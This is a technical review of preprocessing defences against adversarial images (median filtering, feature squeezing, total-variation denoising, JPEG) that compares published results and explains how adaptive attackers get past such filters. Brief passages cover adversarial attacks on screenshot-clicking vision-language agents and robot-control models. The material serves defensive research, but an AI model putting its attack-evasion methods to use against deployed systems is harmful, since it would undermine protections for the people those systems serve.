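FGSM raises some pixel values and lowers others, but this does not help the median filter much. In an evenly grey area with a value of 100, a perturbation of 4 turns every value into 96 or 104. The median is whichever of these is more common in the window, so filtering can change the perturbation's pattern but not its size. A 3×3 filter leaves a checkerboard of +4 and −4 unchanged, because each pixel and its four diagonal neighbours outnumber the other four pixels in the window. JPEG at quality 50 removes the same checkerboard if the area is otherwise flat. The median filter does at least guarantee that if no input pixel changes by more than 4, no output pixel does either.

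Median filters suit sparse perturbations, which change a few pixels by a lot, but gradient-sign perturbations are dense. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) measured both kinds on ImageNet. FGSM altered 99.4% of the pixels, by at most 0.008 on a 0-to-1 scale. The L0 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack altered only 0.3% to 0.5% of them, but by as much as about 0.9.

Xu and colleagues mostly used a 2 by 2 window. Its four pixels have two middle values, and their filter takes the larger one. As a result, a black line one pixel wide on a white background disappears, and a white line of the same width on a black background becomes two pixels wide.

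### Feature squeezing

Feature squeezing uses filters to detect adversarial images rather than to correct them. Xu and colleagues argue that images contain far more detail than a classifier needs, which gives attackers unnecessary freedom to alter them. A squeezer is any operation that turns many similar images into one. Their main squeezers are median filtering and reducing colour depth, the number of levels each pixel value can take.

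To reduce a value between 0 and 1 to $i$ bits, the squeezer multiplies it by $2^i - 1$, rounds the result and divides by $2^i - 1$. Four bits give 16 levels, spaced 17 apart on the 0-to-255 scale. As with JPEG's rounding, a change of 4 may disappear (100 and 104 both become 102) or grow (110 becomes 102 and 114 becomes 119). The review *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) warns that a badly built squeezer may enlarge the perturbation in this way.

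The detector works as follows:

1. Classify the image as it arrives and record the probabilities of all classes.
2. Apply each squeezer to the image and classify each result with the same network.
3. For each squeezer, add up the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. This gives a score between 0 and 2.
4. Reject the image if the highest score exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the network gives an ordinary image probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 before squeezing and 0.86, 0.09 and 0.05 afterwards. The score is 0.04 + 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.08. For an adversarial image, the probabilities might change from 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05 to 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, which gives a score of 1.6.

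Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that no more than 5% of the ordinary images in a training set exceeded it. This requires no adversarial images, so the threshold does not depend on a particular attack.

"Feature Squeezing: Detecting Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks" advises against using a squeezer alone to correct images. A 1-bit colour squeezer, for example, turns every value below 0.5 black and every value above it white. An attacker could set each pixel to 0.49 or 0.51, which looks uniformly grey to a person, and make the squeezer produce any black-and-white picture. The paper's detector would catch this image easily because the classifier's predictions for the original and squeezed versions would differ.

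### How many attacks the detector catches

On MNIST, the best combination, 1-bit colour with a 2 by 2 median filter, detected 98.15% of successful adversarial images and raised false alarms on 3.98% of ordinary ones. For colour photographs, Xu and colleagues combined 5-bit colour, the median filter and non-local means, which averages similar patches from a wider area of the image. This detected 84.53% of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 and 85.94% on ImageNet, with false-alarm rates of 4.93% and 8.33%. The attackers in these tests did not know about the detector, and an attack designed against it can evade detection.

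The false-alarm rate on ImageNet would be a problem in practice. If one image in 1,000 were adversarial, only about one alarm in 100 would be genuine. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. To compare feature squeezing with the MagNet defence, Xu and colleagues lowered its false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10 to 1.28%, which reduced detection to 61.88%. MagNet detected 50.46% at the same false-alarm rate, although it did better than feature squeezing on MNIST.

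The median filter contributed most of the detection on colour photographs. Alone, it caught 83.6% of the attacks on CIFAR-10 and 81.6% on ImageNet. The table compares it with 4-bit colour for several attacks. The Carlini-Wagner rows use the version that targets the next class in the dataset's list. Each figure comes from only about 50 images, so small differences mean little.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 4-bit colour | CIFAR-10, 2 by 2 median | ImageNet, 4-bit colour | ImageNet, 2 by 2 median |
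|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 12.5% | 18.8% | 3.8% | 35.8% |
| I-FGSM | 15.0% | 55.0% | 8.9% | 42.2% |
| DeepFool | 64.2% | 71.7% | 38.1% | 71.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 93.6% | 97.9% | 91.5% | 89.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L0 | 19.2% | 98.1% | 72.7% | 98.2% |

The detector was worst at catching FGSM, the oldest and simplest attack. Xu and colleagues suspect this is because FGSM makes larger changes than the newer attacks. On ImageNet, its perturbations had an average L2 size of 3.0, compared with 0.7 for both DeepFool and the L2 Carlini-Wagner attack.

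Size cannot be the whole explanation, because the L0 perturbations were even larger, at 6.8, and the median filter caught nearly all of them. L0 perturbations consist of isolated pixels, which the filter removes whatever their value. The L2 Carlini-Wagner perturbations are not sparse like this, since they altered about a third of the pixels on ImageNet and three quarters on CIFAR-10. They were probably easy to detect because they were small. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives the same explanation.

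These rates may not apply to adversarial images very close to the decision boundary. If the network gives an image a probability of 0.5 for each of two classes, and squeezing makes it certain of the correct one, the score is only 1. That is below the combined detectors' thresholds of 1.14 on CIFAR-10 and 1.21 on ImageNet, so the image would pass as ordinary even though the filter had corrected its label. Xu and colleagues adjusted the attacks to produce confident mistakes, since a system could easily reject unconfident predictions anyway.

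### Total variation

The total variation of a row of pixels is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbours. The row 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50 has a total variation of 40, all of it from the jump in the middle. If an attacker changes the row to 12, 8, 12, 48, 52, 48, the total variation rises to 4 + 4 + 36 + 4 + 4 = 52, although each value changes by only 2.

A sharp edge from 10 to 50 and a gradual rise between the same values both have a total variation of 40, so blurring the edge doesn't reduce total variation. The sum of squared differences would be 1,600 for the sharp edge but only 320 for a rise in five equal steps, so a filter that minimised it would tend to blur edges.

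Rudin, Osher and Fatemi turned this measure into a denoising method in 1992. For an input image $x$, the filter returns the image $z$ that solves

$$\min_z \; \text{TV}(z) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i (z_i - x_i)^2.$$

The first term favours images with little variation, and the second keeps the output close to the input. As Getreuer (2012), in *Rudin–Osher–Fatemi Total Variation Denoising using Split Bregman*, explains, the total-variation term discourages oscillations but allows jumps. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance, and a larger value means less smoothing. These are the solutions for the altered row:

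| Weight $\lambda$ | Output | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 12, 8, 12, 48, 52, 48 | 52 |
| 1 | 11, 10, 12, 48, 50, 49 | 42 |
| 0.25 | 12, 12, 12, 48, 48, 48 | 36 |
| 0.01 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 0 |

At 0.25, the oscillation is gone and the edge is still sharp, but the jump has shrunk from 40 in the original row to 36. At 0.01, the edge has disappeared too.

The total variation of a two-dimensional image is usually defined as the sum of $\sqrt{h^2 + v^2}$ over all pixels, where $h$ and $v$ are the horizontal and vertical differences at each pixel. Raising every pixel value by 4 doesn't change these differences, so total-variation denoising leaves this perturbation intact, as median filtering does.

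Total-variation denoising is less effective than median filtering against strong isolated noise because its squared term heavily penalises moving a pixel far from its input value. At $\lambda = 0.25$, it lowers a single value of 255 in a long row of 100s by only 8. Getreuer notes that the squared term is based on an assumption of Gaussian noise, which is dense and mostly moderate in size, and that results are better when the assumed noise matches the actual noise. An adversarial perturbation is not random, so this assumption does not guarantee that the filter will remove it.

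### Solving the problem with split Bregman

Goldstein and Osher, in *The Split Bregman Method for L1 Regularized Problems*, describe total-variation denoising as one of the best denoising models and one of the hardest to compute. Total variation uses the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. The absolute value has a kink at zero, so total variation has no derivative where neighbouring pixels are equal. The filter should produce many such flat areas, so an ordinary gradient method has trouble where the solution is likely to be.

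Goldstein and Osher avoid this by treating the differences between neighbours as separate unknowns, $d$. Their solver repeats three steps:

1. Keep $d$ fixed and adjust the image so that it stays close to the input and its differences move closer to $d$. This is a smooth problem that standard methods solve quickly.
2. Keep the image fixed and compute a new $d$ by moving each of the image's differences towards zero by a fixed amount. Differences smaller than this amount become zero.
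3. Record the remaining mismatch between $d$ and the image's actual differences, and use it to correct the next round.

If the fixed amount is 5, the altered row's differences of −4, 4, 36, 4 and −4 become 0, 0, 31, 0 and 0 in the first round. This removes the small oscillations but keeps the jump. The corrections in step 3 eventually bring the image and $d$ into agreement. Goldstein and Osher found that solving each step only roughly was usually most efficient.

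### Random pixel dropout

Guo and colleagues add randomness to total-variation denoising. They call their method "total variance minimization", though it minimizes total variation. It discards part of the image at random and reconstructs the simplest image that fits the rest:

1. For each pixel value, draw a random number $X$ that is 1 or 0 with equal probability. Keep the values where $X = 1$.
2. Find the image $z$ that solves the problem below.
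3. Classify $z$ instead of the original image.

$$\min_z \; \|X \odot (z - x)\|_2 + 0.03 \cdot \text{TV}_2(z)$$

The symbol $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of the two lists, so the discarded values do not affect the result, and the total-variation term alone determines what replaces them. To compute $\text{TV}_2$, Guo and colleagues take the L2 length of the difference between each pair of neighbouring rows and each pair of neighbouring columns, then add these lengths over the three colours. They solve the problem with a split Bregman method.

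Their printed formula has $1 - X$ where the one above has $X$, so it would keep exactly the values they describe as discarded. This has no practical effect here, because at a dropout rate of 0.5 a random half of the values remains either way.

Guo and colleagues expect the reconstruction to remove adversarial perturbations because these "tend to be small and localized". Perturbations from gradient-sign attacks are small but not localized, since they alter almost every pixel. About half of the altered values remain after dropout, so the method must still smooth the perturbation away. In their example image, the perturbation nearly vanishes from the uniform background, but the method also changes the structure of more detailed areas. Guo and colleagues expect those changes to do little harm because they were not designed to mislead the classifier.

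### A warning about the weight

The weight in total-variation denoising has opposite effects in different papers. In the formula of Guo and colleagues, it multiplies the total variation, so a larger weight means more smoothing. In the SHIELD experiments of Das and colleagues, a larger weight means less smoothing, as with $\lambda$ in the Rudin-Osher-Fatemi objective. Accuracy on unaltered images in the SHIELD experiments rose from 69.1% to 73.3% as the weight increased from 10 to 40. A weight of 0.3 blurred the images so much that accuracy was poor.

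The appropriate weight $\lambda$ also depends on the pixel scale. Dividing all values by 255 divides the total variation by 255 but the squared term by 255², so $\lambda$ must be 255 times larger to give the same result. The 0.25 in the example corresponds to about 64 on the 0-to-1 scale.

Das and colleagues also tested ordinary total-variation denoising without random dropout. Their results and those of Guo and colleagues therefore describe two different defences.

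### What each filter does to a clean image

Median filtering and total-variation denoising cannot distinguish adversarial perturbations from real detail, so they also remove some detail from unperturbed images. The table shows the typical effects.

| Detail | JPEG | Median, 3 by 3 | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, sharp edge | Stays, with faint ripples nearby | Does not change | Stays sharp but loses contrast |
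| Line one pixel wide | Mostly stays if it is strong | Disappears | Loses contrast |
| Corner of a bright square | Mostly stays | Loses its outermost pixel | Becomes rounder |
| Gradual change in brightness | May break into visible blocks | Does not change | May turn into steps |
| Faint, fine texture | Disappears | Often becomes coarser | Disappears |

The median filter can remove thin lines, so it is risky for objects that the network recognises by such details, like whiskers or lettering. The loss of accuracy grows quickly with the size of the window. In Xu and colleagues' ImageNet tests, a 2 by 2 window lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 4.3 percentage points and a 3 by 3 window by 7.6. Das and colleagues rejected a 7 by 7 window because it made accuracy extremely poor.

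Pawlicki and Choraś (2021), in *Preprocessing Pipelines including Block-Matching Convolutional Neural Network for Image Denoising*, removed total-variation minimization from a chain of filters for face recognition because its effect was similar to local smoothing. This is reasonable for weak noise, but the two methods treat thin lines and isolated bright pixels very differently.

Both filters are also slower than JPEG compression. Das and colleagues found that median filtering took at least 14 times as long as JPEG, and total-variation denoising at least 22 times as long. At roughly 30 and 50 milliseconds per image, both are still fast enough for many uses.

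### A prediction about attackers who know the filter

Guo and colleagues predicted that a median filter would be a weak defence, though they did not test one. They argued that a filter's most important property is whether an attacker can include it in the attack. This is easy with a median filter because each output is a copy of one of nine input values. A small change to that value changes the output by the same amount, and small changes to the other eight have no effect. Backpropagation can therefore pass gradients through the filter, so FGSM, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack can all target the filter and classifier together.

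They expected their total-variation method to be much stronger for two reasons. Its output is the solution to an optimization problem, which is difficult to differentiate. It also keeps different pixels each time, so the attacker's perturbation must work across the range of possible reconstructions. They expected it to be stronger than fixed filters such as JPEG, colour-depth reduction and non-local means for the same reasons.

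Guo and colleagues could not test this prediction, because their attacker never tried to differentiate through a filter. When the attacker had the weights of networks retrained on filtered images, JPEG and colour-depth reduction did poorly and total variation did better. They took this as a sign that randomness is crucial. But a fixed filter doesn't help an attacker who ignores it, and the methods also remove different details, which could explain the result equally well.

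The argument about differentiation is also weaker for total variation than for JPEG, whose rounding leaves no useful gradient. The solution to the ordinary Rudin-Osher-Fatemi problem changes gradually with the input, and Getreuer notes that it is unique and stable. If the filter has merged three neighbouring values into one flat area, raising one input by 3 raises all three outputs by 1, as long as the area stays flat. The gradient may be hard to compute, but it is useful. Random dropout is a more serious obstacle, although a smooth perturbation spread over many pixels would survive in much the same form whichever values the filter kept.

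Later work supports the prediction for fixed filters but not for randomized ones. *Diversity-enhanced reconstruction as plug-in defenders against adversarial perturbations* states that attackers with full knowledge easily defeat fixed denoisers and can also get past randomized ones by computing gradients as if the filter returned its input unchanged.

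## How the three filters compare when the attacker is unaware of them

Das and colleagues tested JPEG compression, median filtering and total-variation denoising under the same conditions in their evaluation of SHIELD. They used four methods to attack a ResNet-v2 50 on all 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, without accounting for the filters.

The table gives accuracy in per cent for some of their settings. FGSM and I-FGSM had a budget of 4 on the 0-to-255 scale, and the Carlini-Wagner attack used $\kappa = 0$. A smaller total-variation weight means stronger smoothing.

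| Filter | No attack | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool | I-FGSM | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.59 | 10.29 | 9.78 | 7.49 | 18.40 |
| JPEG, quality 100 | 74.95 | 74.37 | 74.41 | 52.52 | 44.00 |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 74.23 | 73.92 | 73.88 | 57.86 | 46.66 |
| JPEG, quality 40 | 71.48 | 71.03 | 71.05 | 62.14 | 51.81 |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 67.72 | 67.32 | 67.34 | 62.43 | 55.81 |
| Median, 3 by 3 | 71.05 | 70.44 | 70.42 | 60.09 | 51.06 |
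| Median, 5 by 5 | 58.48 | 58.19 | 58.06 | 53.59 | 49.71 |
| Total variation, weight 40 | 73.31 | 72.90 | 72.91 | 59.60 | 47.07 |
| Total variation, weight 20 | 71.87 | 71.44 | 71.45 | 61.90 | 50.26 |
| Total variation, weight 10 | 69.14 | 68.69 | 68.74 | 62.40 | 53.56 |
| SHIELD | 72.11 | 71.85 | 71.88 | 65.63 | 59.29 |

### Why every filter beats DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner

Das and colleagues tested fifteen filter settings. With every setting, accuracy under DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner was within 0.7 percentage points of the same filter's accuracy on unaltered images. The lightest JPEG settings gave the highest accuracy, 74.4%, because they damage the image least, and the 5 by 5 median filter gave the lowest because it damages the image most.

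Das and colleagues attribute the recovery to JPEG's quantization, which removes the high frequencies where they say the perturbation lies. That cannot be the main reason at quality 100, where every step size is 1. The size of the perturbations is a better explanation. Their normalized L2 dissimilarity was 0.0020 for DeepFool and 0.0025 for Carlini-Wagner, but 20 to 30 times as large for I-FGSM (0.0533) and FGSM (0.0597).

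If an image's pixel values have a root-mean-square of 0.5, a dissimilarity of 0.0020 means a typical change of 0.001, about a quarter of the smallest step in an 8-bit image. JPEG software works on whole-number pixel values, so rounding the image before compression may already remove part of the perturbation. The table has no row for this rounding alone, so it is unclear how much the compression itself contributes. Both attacks also stop just past the decision boundary. The two columns are therefore better evidence that minimal perturbations are fragile than that the filters are strong.

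### The filters at equal clean accuracy

A filter can look better than another because the experimenters ran it at a gentler setting. JPEG at quality 40, the 3 by 3 median and total variation at weight 20 can be compared more fairly because all three leave a clean accuracy of 71% to 72%. Their accuracies are 51.8%, 51.1% and 50.3% under FGSM, and 62.1%, 60.1% and 61.9% under I-FGSM. With 50,000 images, gaps of one or two points are probably not due to chance, but they are too small to decide which filter to use.

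JPEG and total variation also match at other strengths. JPEG at quality 60 and total variation at weight 30 both have about 73% clean accuracy and 60.7% accuracy under I-FGSM, although JPEG is about one point ahead under FGSM. The two methods discard different details yet perform similarly, so the strength of the smoothing may matter more than the method. The exception is the 5 by 5 median, which loses 17 points of clean accuracy and scores below JPEG at quality 20 in every column.

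Stronger filtering raises accuracy under FGSM but lowers it on clean images. Reducing JPEG quality from 100 to 20 raises accuracy under FGSM by 11.8 points and lowers clean accuracy by 7.2. On a mix of clean images and images altered by this FGSM attack, quality 20 would give higher average accuracy than quality 100 only if more than 38% of the images were attacked. Against I-FGSM, compressing below quality 30 brings no further gain.

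The filters also change which attack is the most dangerous. FGSM is the weakest of the four attacks on the bare network, but it does the most damage with any of the filters. I-FGSM beats FGSM by 11 points without a filter but falls behind it with every filter. Kurakin's group saw the same reversal when they photographed printed adversarial images.

The filters differ more clearly in speed than in accuracy. Compared with JPEG compression, median filtering took at least 14 times as long and total-variation denoising at least 22 times as long. These timings come from one desktop computer, using the Pillow library for JPEG and median filtering and scikit-image for total variation. Better code might narrow the gap, but JPEG also has hardware support, and Intel's video circuits compressed the same images up to 24 times faster than the software did.

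### How to read "98% of attacks"

The abstract of the SHIELD paper claims that the approach eliminates up to 98% of grey-box attacks. The figure comes from JPEG alone, at quality 100 and against DeepFool:

$$\frac{74.41 - 9.78}{75.59 - 9.78} = \frac{64.63}{65.81} \approx 98\%.$$

This is the share of the lost accuracy that the filter restored against the attack that is easiest to undo. The same filter restored 45% of the accuracy lost to FGSM. JPEG at quality 20, the best single filter against FGSM, restored 65%.

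SHIELD restores 72% against FGSM and leads both gradient-sign columns of the table by just over three points. Part of that lead may come from its retrained networks, whose weights the attacker did not have.

### Larger perturbations

Guo and colleagues tested the same four attacks with much larger perturbations, up to a dissimilarity of about 0.08. Their defences included JPEG at quality 75, total-variation minimization with random pixel dropout, and two methods not tested in the SHIELD experiments. One averages the network's predictions over 30 random crops of the image. The other, image quilting, rebuilds the image from small patches of clean photographs.

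When the network had trained only on ordinary images, it correctly classified 30% to 40% of the adversarial images after total-variation denoising or quilting, and 40% to 60% after cropping. The highest achievable accuracy was 76%. Guo and colleagues note that cropping had an advantage because the network had seen random crops during training but none of the other transformations.

They then retrained a network for each defence and gave the attacker the new weights, but still not the transformation. The table shows accuracy in per cent at a dissimilarity of 0.06. The last column shows results for a network that another group trained on adversarial images made with FGSM.

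| Attack | Total variation | Cropping | Quilting | Training on FGSM images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.29 | 65.41 | 69.66 | 80.3 |
| FGSM | 31.37 | 49.52 | 39.55 | 69.15 |
| I-FGSM | 40.99 | 43.89 | 33.22 | 5.07 |
| DeepFool | 44.69 | 44.92 | 34.54 | 1.84 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 48.41 | 41.06 | 30.51 | 22.23 |

FGSM is still the hardest attack for total variation when all the perturbations have the same average L2 size, so size cannot be the only reason FGSM survives smoothing. Carlini-Wagner is the hardest attack for cropping and quilting. If the attacker used the best attack for each image, total variation would keep at most 31%.

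Guo and colleagues write that their defences are 18 to 24 times more robust against DeepFool than the adversarially trained network. The comparison favours the filters, as they acknowledge, because the attacker knew everything about that network but only part of the filtered systems. The adversarially trained network also has a different architecture from the filtered systems.

JPEG is missing from the table. Guo and colleagues call it a weak defence in this setting, but in the SHIELD experiments it matches total variation. This could be because Guo's group used larger perturbations and fixed the JPEG quality at 75, which is mild compression, and because their total-variation method also discards half of the pixel values.

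Attacks with the same reported dissimilarity may still differ in strength. On the 0-to-1 scale, changing every value of a picture with a root-mean-square of 0.5 by 4/255 gives a dissimilarity of 0.031. Das and colleagues report almost twice that for FGSM, which would make sense if they used pixel values from −1 to 1. In that case, the dissimilarity of 0.06 reported by Guo and colleagues corresponds to an FGSM budget of about 8/255 rather than 4/255.

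### The dispute over enlarged perturbations

DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner normally produce perturbations far smaller than 0.06. To reach that size, Guo and colleagues increased DeepFool's steps and multiplied the finished Carlini-Wagner perturbation by a constant. Shaham and colleagues adopted the same multiplication in their tests. Das and colleagues refused to, arguing that arbitrary scaling violates the criterion these attacks optimize.

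If the classifier's score is linear, a perturbation that just reaches the decision boundary changes the score by exactly the amount needed to change the label. Enlarging the perturbation 24 times, from 0.0025 to 0.06, multiplies that change by 24, so a filter would have to remove about 96% of the perturbation to restore the label. With DeepFool's usual overshoot, removing 2% is enough. Real networks are not linear over such distances, so the 96% is only a rough guide.

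Scaling up the perturbations gives a better test of a filter than the unscaled attacks, because real attackers have no reason to stop at the smallest change that works if a somewhat larger one is still invisible. Das and colleagues are right that an enlarged perturbation is no longer the one the attack was designed to find, and an attack that maximised the loss at a dissimilarity of 0.06 would probably do more damage. Raising $\kappa$ would also give a better test than scaling.

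The choice of perturbation size has a large effect on the published numbers. Total-variation methods keep 69% to 73% accuracy under Carlini-Wagner in the SHIELD experiments and 48% in those of Guo's group. The methods and networks also differ, but the perturbations in the Guo experiments are many times larger, which leaves far more for the filter to remove.

### Does JPEG's good showing hold up elsewhere?

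Shaham and colleagues compared JPEG with five other filters, but did not test median filtering or total-variation denoising. JPEG did as well as or better than the others in most cases, though soft-thresholding and a method that simplifies small patches did better against large FGSM perturbations.

All the results are somewhat optimistic because the filters were tuned for this setting. JPEG also reduced accuracy on unaltered images by 7.3 points, compared with 4.5 for soft-thresholding, so part of JPEG's lead may reflect stronger filtering.

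*On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) measures how the benefit of JPEG compression shrinks as the attack budget grows. The tests used 10,000 ImageNet images and a ResNet-152, whose accuracy on clean images is 78.9% without JPEG and 75.1% with it. The attacks appear to ignore the filter. The last row gives results for a network trained on PGD images, whose clean accuracy is only 45.4%.

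| Defence and attack | Budget 1 | Budget 2 | Budget 4 | Budget 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, PGD | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| JPEG, PGD | 63.7% | 56.0% | 45.5% | 27.1% |
| JPEG, FGSM | 59.9% | 46.4% | 30.9% | 22.3% |
| JPEG, I-FGSM with momentum | 57.8% | 44.8% | 24.2% | 6.3% |
| Training on PGD images, PGD | 45.3% | 45.0% | 45.0% | 44.8% |

JPEG gives much higher accuracy than adversarial training at a budget of 1 but much lower accuracy at 8. Adding momentum to the attack makes each step follow an average of the past gradients as well as the current one. At a budget of 8, the attack with momentum lowers accuracy with JPEG to 6.3%, so an attacker with that budget can defeat the filter without knowing it exists.

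In a small face-recognition test, Pawlicki and Choraś ran PGD on about 95 portraits of 14 people. Accuracy under attack was 21.1% without a defence and 92.6% with JPEG at quality 20. A chain of five filters that included JPEG and total-variation minimization reached only 36.8%, but removing total-variation minimization from the chain raised accuracy to 90.5%. Over-smoothing is the likely cause of the full chain's poor result, although they do not report its accuracy on clean portraits.

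JPEG also helps protect newer kinds of model against attackers who are unaware of it. *MissClick* (Ran and Zhao, 2026) attacked vision-language models that look at a screenshot and decide where to click. Perturbations with a budget of 16/255 caused a wrong click in 73% to 75% of cases. JPEG compression and Gaussian blur cut this to between 13% and 21%, but reduced clean accuracy by up to five points.

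*DRIFT* (2026) reports a sharper dependence on JPEG quality for models that control robots. The attack alters one patch of the image. At quality 75 and above, it still succeeded 75% to 100% of the time on two of the four groups of tasks. Compression to about quality 50 or 60 reduced its success rate to between 0% and 12% on three of the four groups.

### The argument for preprocessing

The case for filtering rests on three premises:

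1. Adversarial perturbations differ from the content of ordinary images.
2. A filter can therefore remove the perturbation and keep the content.
3. The attacker cannot adjust the perturbation so that it survives the filter.

Guo and colleagues list nearly the same conditions as goals for their defences. Testing with an unaware attacker assumes that the third condition holds, so the results can support only the first two.

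### Are perturbations high-frequency noise?

The first premise is usually that photographs consist mostly of low frequencies and perturbations mostly of high ones. *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (2020) provides some evidence for this. It compares the DCT coefficients of 200 CIFAR-10 images before and after several attacks, and finds that all the attacks mostly changed middle and high frequencies. But it measures the relative change in each coefficient. Natural images have small high-frequency coefficients, so even noise spread evenly over all frequencies would cause larger relative changes there.

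Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, also found that adversarial perturbations against ordinarily trained networks tend towards high frequencies. Training a network on adversarial images shifted the perturbations against it towards low frequencies.

Other results contradict the general claim. *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) called it a common myth, because the frequencies of the perturbations varied with the dataset and the architecture. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021), Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues computed how strongly each frequency in a PGD perturbation affects the network's largest logit and averaged the result over whole validation sets. For ordinarily trained networks, the influence was greatest at high frequencies on CIFAR-10 but at low to middle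 frequencies on ImageNet.

A second experiment supported the same conclusion. Maiya and colleagues trained networks on images from which they had randomly deleted 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies. Accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10 and about 35% on ImageNet. Conclusions about frequencies drawn from CIFAR-10 may therefore be wrong for larger photographs.

Maiya and colleagues think the early success of JPEG and blurring misled researchers into inferring that adversarial perturbations lie in the high frequencies, because both filters suppress those frequencies. Removing the low frequencies instead would not test this inference, because it also destroys the information the network needs to recognise the picture, so a drop in accuracy would prove nothing about the perturbation.

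Image size alone does not account for the differences between datasets. *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) compares CIFAR-10 with SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs with the same image dimensions. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 were sensitive to both low- and high-frequency noise, while those trained on SVHN were sensitive to low-frequency noise but not to noise at the highest frequencies.

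*Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) gives a simpler explanation, that a perturbation is concentrated in the frequencies to which the target network is most sensitive. It places the peak for ordinary ImageNet networks at middle and high frequencies, higher than Maiya and colleagues do, but both studies reject the idea that all perturbations occupy a single frequency range.

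*Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) tested wavelets for separating perturbations from image content on three datasets and four networks. No wavelet separated the two completely, and the largest differences were in the finer parts of the low-frequency bands.

The first premise is therefore true only in a weak sense. Perturbations often have a different mix of frequencies from photographs, but the frequencies overlap, and the perturbation's mix depends on the network. High frequencies also contain information that a network can use to classify images. When Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet networks on images without the low frequencies, accuracy exceeded 50%, although people could hardly see anything in the pictures. Filters that remove fine detail discard some of this information, which helps to explain why accuracy on clean images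 falls at low JPEG qualities.

### How much of a perturbation must a filter remove?

Niu and colleagues tested the second premise in an ideal case where the defender knows the perturbation exactly. They removed part of the perturbation and added the rest to the original image. This separates the effect of removing the perturbation from the damage a real filter does to the image.

For FGSM with a budget of 8, deleting a random half of the perturbation barely changed accuracy. Deleting 80% raised accuracy only from 11% to 17%, compared with 79% on clean images. Even at a budget of 1, deleting 80% left accuracy nearly 30 points below the clean level.

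The linear approximation behind FGSM predicts roughly this result, although Niu and colleagues found it surprising. Every altered value contributes to the rise in the loss, so deleting a random 80% of the changes leaves about 20% of the effect, equivalent to a full FGSM attack with a budget of 1.6 instead of 8. On the undefended network, FGSM left 16.4% accuracy at a budget of 1 and 11% at a budget of 2, so the 17% result is close to the prediction. An FGSM perturbation with a budget of 8 is several times stronger than it needs to be, and a filter must remove nearly all of it before the network recovers the correct label.

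Niu and colleagues also split PGD perturbations into one low-frequency and three high-frequency bands. They removed bands from the perturbation and left the image alone, which let them run the control that Maiya's group considered impossible with ordinary filters. Removing only the low or only the high frequencies helped little, because either part of the spectrum was enough to fool the network by itself. At a budget of 8, accuracy stayed at 2% or less until they removed low and high bands together, which raised it to 70%.

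This makes it harder to explain JPEG's results by the removal of high frequencies. With JPEG, the same network kept 27.1% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 8, far more than when Niu and colleagues deleted the high-frequency part of the perturbation. JPEG also rounds low-frequency coefficients, though more finely, and blurs colour. It changes the image under the perturbation too, and tests by Wang's group with flipped images suggest that a perturbation from a repeated attack may depend on the exact pixel values around it.

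The second premise therefore holds for minimal perturbations, where removing a few per cent is enough, but fails for large gradient-sign perturbations unless the filter is so strong that it also damages the picture. The third premise is the weakest. In *DRIFT*'s robot experiments, including JPEG at quality 50 in the attack raised its success rate from 2% to 28.7%.

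## How an attacker takes the filter into account

An attacker who knows about the filter tries to maximize the loss of the whole system, $L(f(g(x)),y)$. By the chain rule, its gradient with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x)),y) = J_g(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_z L(f(z),y)\Big|_{z=g(x)}.$$

The right-hand factor is the classifier's gradient, taken at the filtered image. $J_g(x)$ is the filter's Jacobian, a table of how fast each output value changes with each input value. If the filter rounds values, almost every entry is zero, and so is the product. FGSM, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack then have no direction in which to change the image.

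### A missing gradient is not a missing adversarial example

If a defender rounds an unprotected network's logits to the nearest thousandth, hardly any labels change, so nearly all adversarial images still work, but the gradient becomes zero almost everywhere. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) give much the same example in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, and point out that an attacker can still estimate the slope from finite differences, by changing the image slightly and comparing the outputs, or can delete the rounding.

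Rounding the logits in this way is gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" when the masking follows from the design of the defence, rather than from something the network learned in training. They distinguish three kinds:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because the defence contains a step such as rounding or because of numerical errors. JPEG compression shatters gradients.
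- Stochastic gradients change from run to run, because the defence uses random numbers. Total-variation minimization with random pixel dropout has this property.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from long chains of computation, in which backpropagation multiplies many factors. A hundred factors of 0.8 shrink a gradient to about 0.0000000002 of its size, and a hundred factors of 1.2 enlarge it 80 million times.

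Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partially.

A later defence, k-Winners-Take-All, masks gradients on purpose. It keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes to the image make the output jump. Its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, was 13.1%, or 50.0% if the network had trained on adversarial images. Tramèr and colleagues attacked it using the average slope around each image, estimated from 20,000 random perturbations. Accuracy fell to 0% without adversarial training and 0.16% with it.

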